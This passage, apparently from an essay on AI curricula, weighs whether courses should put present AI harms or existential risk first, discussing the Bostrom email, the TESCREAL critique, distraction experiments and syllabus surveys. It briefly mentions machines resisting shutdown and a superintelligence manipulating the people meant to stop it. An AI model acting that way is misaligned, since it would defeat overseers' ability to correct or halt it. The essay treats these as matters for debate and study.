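Torres found an email that Bostrom had sent to the Extropian mailing list 26 years before it surfaced in January 2023. In it, Bostrom used a racial slur and asserted that Black people were less intelligent than white people. Stanford AI Alignment stopped giving away copies of his *Superintelligence* after reading the email, according to Tiku's article in the Anchorage Daily News. Mukobi, who describes himself as biracial, thought the message was "sus" but blamed Bostrom for it, not the movement.

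In *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom completely repudiated the message and said it had not represented his views even when he wrote it. He denied supporting eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", but favoured giving parents wide choice about genetic screening and some kinds of enhancement. He left it to others to debate whether genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups. Torres complained that Bostrom had apologised for the slur without withdrawing the claim about race. The complaint is about half right, since Bostrom disowned the whole email but would not say that the claim was false. An Oxford investigation concluded that August that Bostrom was not a racist and that his apology was sincere.

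Gebru and Torres reject Mukobi's distinction. They cite other messages from the same mailing list in which leading figures ranked races by intelligence, so the failure was not Bostrom's alone. But Bostrom wrote the email before Mukobi was born, and Mukobi came to AI safety through animal welfare. The mailing list, which he never read, seems to be weak evidence about his reasons.

Ending the giveaway was still sensible, because a free book is a kind of welcome and some newcomers would have taken this one badly. Joyce Ekakoro, an Oxford student, told the student newspaper Cherwell that arriving as a member of a minority was difficult enough, and that the email had tainted her time there.

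The email does not change the strength of Bostrom's argument that a machine might resist being switched off, so it does not settle whether to assign his book. A teacher who also wanted students to judge the history could assign a chapter alongside his 2002 paper. The paper would serve better than the email because Bostrom published it as scholarship and it lists the worry about who has children among existential risks.

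### Who belongs in the bundle

Brennan thinks the TESCREAL concept helps explain assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share without noticing. Brennan suggests that a medieval peasant would see at once how much Republicans and Democrats agree on. But it is a mistake to assume that everyone who holds one of the TESCREAL beliefs holds the rest. Many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who also criticize how people talk about AGI, warn that sceptics including Gebru and Torres risk making what they criticize look more uniform than it is.

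Torres has defined "TESCREAList" inconsistently. The 2023 article defines the term in one place as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and in another as anyone linked to more than one of its ideologies. A student who attends an effective altruism club and reads LessWrong might qualify under the looser definition. In the later reply to sceptics, Torres says a TESCREAList must believe that we ought to create a posthuman species, and adds that Gebru may disagree. Gebru had said at the 2023 event that the rationalist and effective altruist part of the bundle need not be transhumanist, and that the urge to maximise something runs through all of it.

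The stricter definition largely resolves Brennan's complaint, but it leaves out anyone who simply doesn't want AI to kill people, and that may be most of the students in a safety course.

Students have also taken up the term. In *P(doom)*, an October opinion piece in Felix, the student newspaper of Imperial College London, Mathur (2026) uses it to argue that the cautious and accelerationist camps share an understanding from which the public is excluded. He calls the work of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours commendable and is inclined to believe that the investor Jaan Tallinn's fear of AI is sincere. But he also describes nearly all the powerful players as right-of-centre Americans just after introducing one of them as Canadian, a mistake that is easy to make when one term covers so many people.

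### Whether origins discredit an idea

Galton also pioneered correlation and regression, which researchers now use to detect discrimination. Nobody thinks his politics make those results false. Nor do the origins of the claim that AI could escape human control make it false, as Häggström rightly insists. He breaks the claim into three parts: people can build machines far better than humans at whatever it takes to gain power, they may do so fairly soon, and such machines may have goals unlike ours unless someone prevents it. None of these parts refers to posthumans or depends on anyone wanting them. Gebru and Torres can't use their history to show that any part is false, or to estimate whether the risk is one in ten or one in a million.

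The TESCREAL argument can show where to look for blind spots. People who have spent years imagining a future in space may treat present injustice as minor, or forget to ask whose future they have in mind. *Whose Safety?* (2026) uses the argument this way, contending that the "humanity" in these visions leaves out Black and marginalised people. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports a related charge, that elites dwell on extinction because it is the one AI harm likely to reach them. These are good reasons to check which dangers a reading list omits. They also matter to a student who believes in existential risk mainly because the people at the club seem clever and well informed, since that student is relying on the community's judgement rather than on the case for the risk itself.

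Brennan goes too far the other way in saying that the real disagreement is about facts and has little to do with philosophy. Two people who agree that the chance of extinction is one in a thousand may still disagree about how much to spend on preventing it, because only one of them counts the people who would never be born. Brennan also charges that Torres rejects technological progress altogether, but this doesn't answer Gebru, who wants engineers to build things they can test.

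Critics have motives too. When Midlane (2025), in *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite*, asked why Torres had started a podcast, Torres answered, "To destroy the TESCREAL movement!" and then admitted that this was a bit grandiose. Häggström accuses Gebru and Torres of cutting the end off a quotation from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who had gone on to say that bias and discrimination need urgent attention. The charge is serious because the missing words contradict the picture of Hinton as indifferent to present harm. But Häggström also offers what he labels as speculation, that ethicists dismiss extinction because their politics leave no room for a disaster that strikes everyone equally. This is the same kind of argument that he objects to in Gebru and Torres's paper. Students would learn more about whether AI systems develop unintended goals by repeating the experiments, as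 Harvard's course has them do, than by examining either side's motives.

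## Which harms a course should put first

A teacher who takes no donor's money and has no interest in a posthuman future still has to decide what to leave out. Critics of existential-risk teaching expect the losses to fall on people whom AI is already harming. Applied to a classroom, their distraction claim has four steps:

1. Attention and class hours are limited.
2. Existential risk takes a growing share of them.
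3. Present harms therefore get less.
4. Remedies suffer, because fewer people learn to design them or demand them.

Gebru was talking about public debate when she complained of a "hijacked" conversation, and her complaint includes all four steps. Alex Hanna, a sociologist at Gebru's institute, and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar complaint in a 2023 *Scientific American* essay, using the title to ask readers to focus on real harm "over the end-of-humanity hype".

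In 2025 the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of AI companies, went further and argued that warnings about existential risk help the industry. It said these warnings make flawed systems look all-powerful, encourage an arms race with China and reduce policy debate to a choice between speeding up and slowing down. It also said that talk of AGI gives engineers authority over fields they have never worked in, while nurses and parents have to fight for a say in how hospitals and schools use AI. These charges are about industry and government. The one about expertise is the easiest to apply to a course, since a teacher also decides who counts as an expert when choosing speakers, for example by inviting five from AI labs and none from a hospital.

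In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break the distraction argument into premises and find it largely unsupported, though they concede that some distraction is possible. They think ChatGPT explains the surges in both AI investment and worry, so the worry need not have caused the investment. They also note that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what they would expect if existential risk were distracting him. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, and much of their evidence on public attention comes from a single 2023 article.

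Defenders of teaching existential risk mainly reply that attention isn't always zero-sum, but this reply is weaker in a classroom. A legislature can pass an extra bill, while a teacher has a fixed number of hours. The distraction claim is therefore right that, in any single course, an hour on extinction takes time from something else. That hour would not necessarily have gone to discrimination, though. It might replace another lecture on neural networks or, in a student club, an evening the members would have spent on something unrelated.

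### Whether the harms share a cause

In its written reply to Tiku's article, Open Philanthropy repeated Levine's point that both kinds of harm come from systems not behaving as intended. It also drew a comparison with climate change, saying that nobody thinks concern about a large future rise in sea level distracts from today's storms, and it saw no reason why AI should be different. It expected some of the same guardrails to work for both kinds of harm.

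The climate comparison is fair as a point about attention, but it assumes without showing that the same remedies would address both kinds of harm. Rising seas and worse storms have the same main cause, so cutting emissions helps with both. A test for hidden goals in a model does nothing for someone a bank has wrongly refused a mortgage. Swoboda and colleagues give the reverse example that removing biased and toxic material from a dataset may do little about extinction.

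Ethics researchers also reject safety researchers' diagnosis of why AI systems cause harm. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, safety researchers often trace a failure to a badly specified objective, whereas ethics researchers ask whose interests the objective serves. Paul Edwards's list of "ultraserious" problems included autonomous weapons. A weapon that kills the person its operators chose has done what they wanted, and better alignment would make it more reliable.

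Raji, Scheuerman and Amironesei (2021), in *You Can't Sit With Us*, add that engineers are often absent when a company makes the decision that leads to harm. Executives, marketing and sales staff may decide how to use a system without telling its builders the context. A course that treats every harm as an engineering error would mislead students about whom to hold responsible.

Present harms offer another way to connect the two subjects. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI does now can make other existential risks worse, even if nobody ever builds AGI. This gives a safety teacher a reason to cover that damage. An ethicist may still dislike the reason, because discrimination is bad whether or not it affects the chance of human extinction.

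### What alarming headlines did to public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about existential risk makes people less concerned about the harms AI is already causing. They recruited 10,800 people for three online experiments between February and June 2024, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines, with opening lines, about existential risks from AI. Other groups read about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style the same across topics.

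The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm did not fall, and in the first experiment rose by 0.18 points. Respondents consistently thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

One result does look like distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the large number of tests, this difference just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The third experiment, which had more participants, showed no such drop.

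This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias, but much weaker evidence about class time, which a teacher has to divide even if students rate both dangers ten out of ten. Reading five headlines is also much less exposure than spending months in a club where most of the regulars agree. A curriculum is more like an institution's agenda than an individual's level of worry, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It argues that the experiments count against the idea that individuals are simply distracted, but leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

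### What teachers put on their syllabuses

For years, researchers have surveyed what ethics courses teach, though not to decide which harms should come first. *What Do We Teach When We Teach Tech Ethics?* (Fiesler, Garrett and Beard, 2020) analysed 115 technology ethics syllabuses that instructors had shared online. The most common topics were law and policy, privacy and surveillance, and the social effects of AI and data science, according to *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (Dougherty, 2026).

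In *More Than "If Time Allows"* (2020), the same three researchers, Garrett, Beard and Fiesler, looked at AI alone. Of 31 AI ethics courses, 87% covered bias and 26% covered the future of AI. The 26% figure is a poor measure of how many courses taught existential risk, because it includes the future of jobs and some courses covered the existential threat under philosophy. Raji and colleagues surveyed 254 courses and had full syllabuses for 84. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was among the works that computer science courses cited most often. Humanities and social science courses tended to assign books on discrimination, such as Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression*. Existential risk had therefore reached some ethics courses before donors began paying student organisers on a large scale in 2022. The harms students learned about depended partly on the department.

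In the newest count, *Mapping Social and Environmental Dimensions in AI Ethics Education*, Hooper (2026) sorted the topics in 24 AI ethics syllabuses from 2023 to 2025. Of 285 entries, 127 covered present and near-term applications and nine covered hypothetical futures, including AGI and the singularity. If existential risk was displacing present harms in these courses, it was doing so with very few entries. AI's environmental harms also received only nine entries, so teachers can neglect a present harm even when they give existential risk little attention.

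Hooper found the courses by searching Google for "AI ethics" with words such as "course" and "syllabus". That search would tend to miss courses with "AI safety" in the title, where displacement is most likely. A list of topics also doesn't show how long a class spent on each. Andrews, Kanubala and colleagues (2025), in *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education*, used a language model to score another 24 syllabuses against 20 criteria, such as whether a course names harms and deals with historical inequities. The scores show how a course treats justice but not which topics it dropped to make room for others.

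Nobody appears to have measured displacement in curricula. The 2020 and 2026 figures can't be used to measure it, because the first is a share of courses and the second is a count of topics. To measure it properly, researchers would have to follow the same courses for several years, record the hours spent on each topic and ask teachers what they had cut. They would have to include safety courses, and ideally they would include the clubs too.

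Ordinary technical material has probably crowded out much more ethics teaching than existential risk has. Garrett and colleagues cite a review of AI, machine learning and data science courses at 20 leading American computer science programmes, in which only 12% of the technical courses mentioned any ethical topic. Dougherty reports two later surveys of whole degree programmes. In one, 33% of 250 programmes required a separate computing ethics course. In the other, which also counted ethics taught inside technical courses, 55% of 100 American programmes required some ethics teaching.

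Dougherty also doubts that ethics has to displace anything, since a useful discussion can take fifteen minutes. Dougherty's example is Rice's theorem, which shows that no algorithm can decide every interesting question about what computer programs do. A class that has just proved it could ask which companies are promising the impossible. Dougherty applies the theorem both to automated content moderation and to checking that an AI system is "aligned", so teachers from either camp could use the discussion. Fifteen minutes is not enough, however, to study how a predictive policing system affects a neighbourhood.

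### Whether the risk is still hypothetical

It is harder to justify spending limited course time on a danger that is only hypothetical. Tiku's article called rogue AI "a purely hypothetical risk". *Big bang, low bar*, which defends taking the subject seriously, quotes that phrase as an example of dismissiveness. In the Anchorage Daily News's version of the article, Edwards was asked in 2023 whether AI could take over all the computers it would need to end humanity. He said there were "too many humans in the loop" and would be "for 20 or 30 years".

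Swoboda and colleagues consider a similar argument, that people would notice a dangerous system and turn it off. They reply that a system far better than people at planning and persuasion could manipulate whoever was meant to stop it. But they assume a superintelligence, so their reply can't show that the danger is more than hypothetical.

Deliberate misuse is easier to demonstrate. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers had an AI system designed to find medicines generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known. Designing a molecule is still far from making it, let alone killing everyone with it. But a teacher can cover misuse without asking students to imagine a machine that doesn't exist yet. Edwards's point about humans in the loop is also less reassuring here, because one of those humans may be the attacker.

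The likelihood of extinction remains a matter of judgement. Hoes and Gilardi mention a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of an outcome that bad from human-level AI. That figure is an informed guess, and a class could usefully spend an hour on how people arrive at such numbers.

The chemistry experiment would suit an ethics class just as well. Students could discuss who should be held responsible for the harm if someone used such a system in an attack, and how much of their method the researchers should publish.

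### Proposals for teaching both

Several researchers want to end the dispute by defining safety more broadly. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) count any research aimed at reducing harm from AI as safety research, including work on bias, privacy and the unlicensed use of artists' work, and they would judge each project on its merits. Their definition removes a bad reason for leaving a topic out of a course, namely that it isn't about safety, but a teacher who accepts it still has to weigh a common injustice against an unlikely disaster.

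Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reach a similar position in *AI Safety for Everyone*, a review of 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. They sorted the risks into eight types. The largest group of papers dealt with "noise and outliers", meaning systems that fail on messy or unusual data. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, which includes whether a system will let people correct it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh warn that presenting safety as a project about extinction may drive away people who would gladly work on other safety problems.

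Their numbers depend on how they chose papers. They searched for "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", so they unsurprisingly found many papers about noisy data. They stopped searching in November 2023 and left out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the reading for campus groups comes from. The review gives a teacher a good list of neglected subjects for a safety course, but it doesn't describe what campus groups teach.

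In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller use data on who works with whom to argue for integrating AI safety and ethics. They studied 6,442 papers in the two fields from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same field, and that 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the fields. If these findings are right, a university may struggle to find one person who can teach both.

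More hopefully, 51% of the 4,564 authors in the same data with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields. Sharing keywords is a weak test of expertise, but it suggests that many researchers know something about the other side's problems even if they seldom write papers with its members. Roytburg and Miller also report that safety researchers complain in return that calls for "justice" can be too vague for an engineer to act on. A combined course would have to answer that complaint as well as the distraction claim.

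A graduate course in the University of Amsterdam's AI master's programme offers a partial model. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (Lučić, 2022) reports on two academic years of teaching the course, which covered fairness, accountability, confidentiality and transparency and centred on a group project in which students tried to reproduce published research. Harvard's safety course later used the same method, but the Amsterdam course applied it to present harms.

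### One course planned three ways

The following plans are invented examples. Each covers ten weeks with two class hours a week, 20 hours in all. The third borrows its headings from *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025), in which Weuts, Bleher and colleagues designed a semester course around five types of failure.

| Weeks | Present harms first | Catastrophic risk first | Organised by shared causes |
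|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Bias in lending and hiring | How training produces unintended goals | Flawed data |
| 3–4 | Surveillance and privacy | Testing models and looking inside them | Flawed goals |
| 5–6 | Labour and artists' rights | Supervising systems more capable than people | Failure in new conditions |
| 7–8 | Law and compensation | Biological and cyber attacks | Flawed human use |
| 9–10 | Environmental costs; catastrophic risk | International policy; present harms | Weak oversight |

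Under the first plan, the course spends two hours on catastrophic risk. Students would hear the argument and perhaps discuss it, but they would have no time to repeat an experiment on unintended goals or to learn how people might supervise a system that knows more than its supervisors. They would probably leave with the same opinion of the risk they had when they arrived.

The second plan leaves two hours for present harms. The course would almost certainly drop labour and compensation, because they have the least to do with the technical material. It would probably keep bias as a small example of misalignment, which is how Levine described it, and students might never ask who profits from a biased system.

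In the third plan, each cause gets two hours on a present harm and two on a possible catastrophe. The hours on flawed data, for instance, could cover a lending model trained on past discrimination and then a chatbot trained on instructions for making a weapon. This plan is the most balanced, with ten hours on each kind of harm, but also the shallowest, and its headings are biased toward systems that fail. A surveillance system that does what a government ordered doesn't fit easily under any of them, and neither does Gebru and Torres's question about whether anyone should build AGI at all. A teacher could set aside the last two hours for harms that people intend, but that would halve the time on oversight.

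Whether any of these plans reduces the time spent on present harms depends on what the university taught before. Replacing the first plan with the second would cut that time from 18 hours to two, which is the loss critics fear. But if the second plan replaced a technical course that never mentioned ethics, like most of those in the 20-programme review, students would spend two more hours on present harms.
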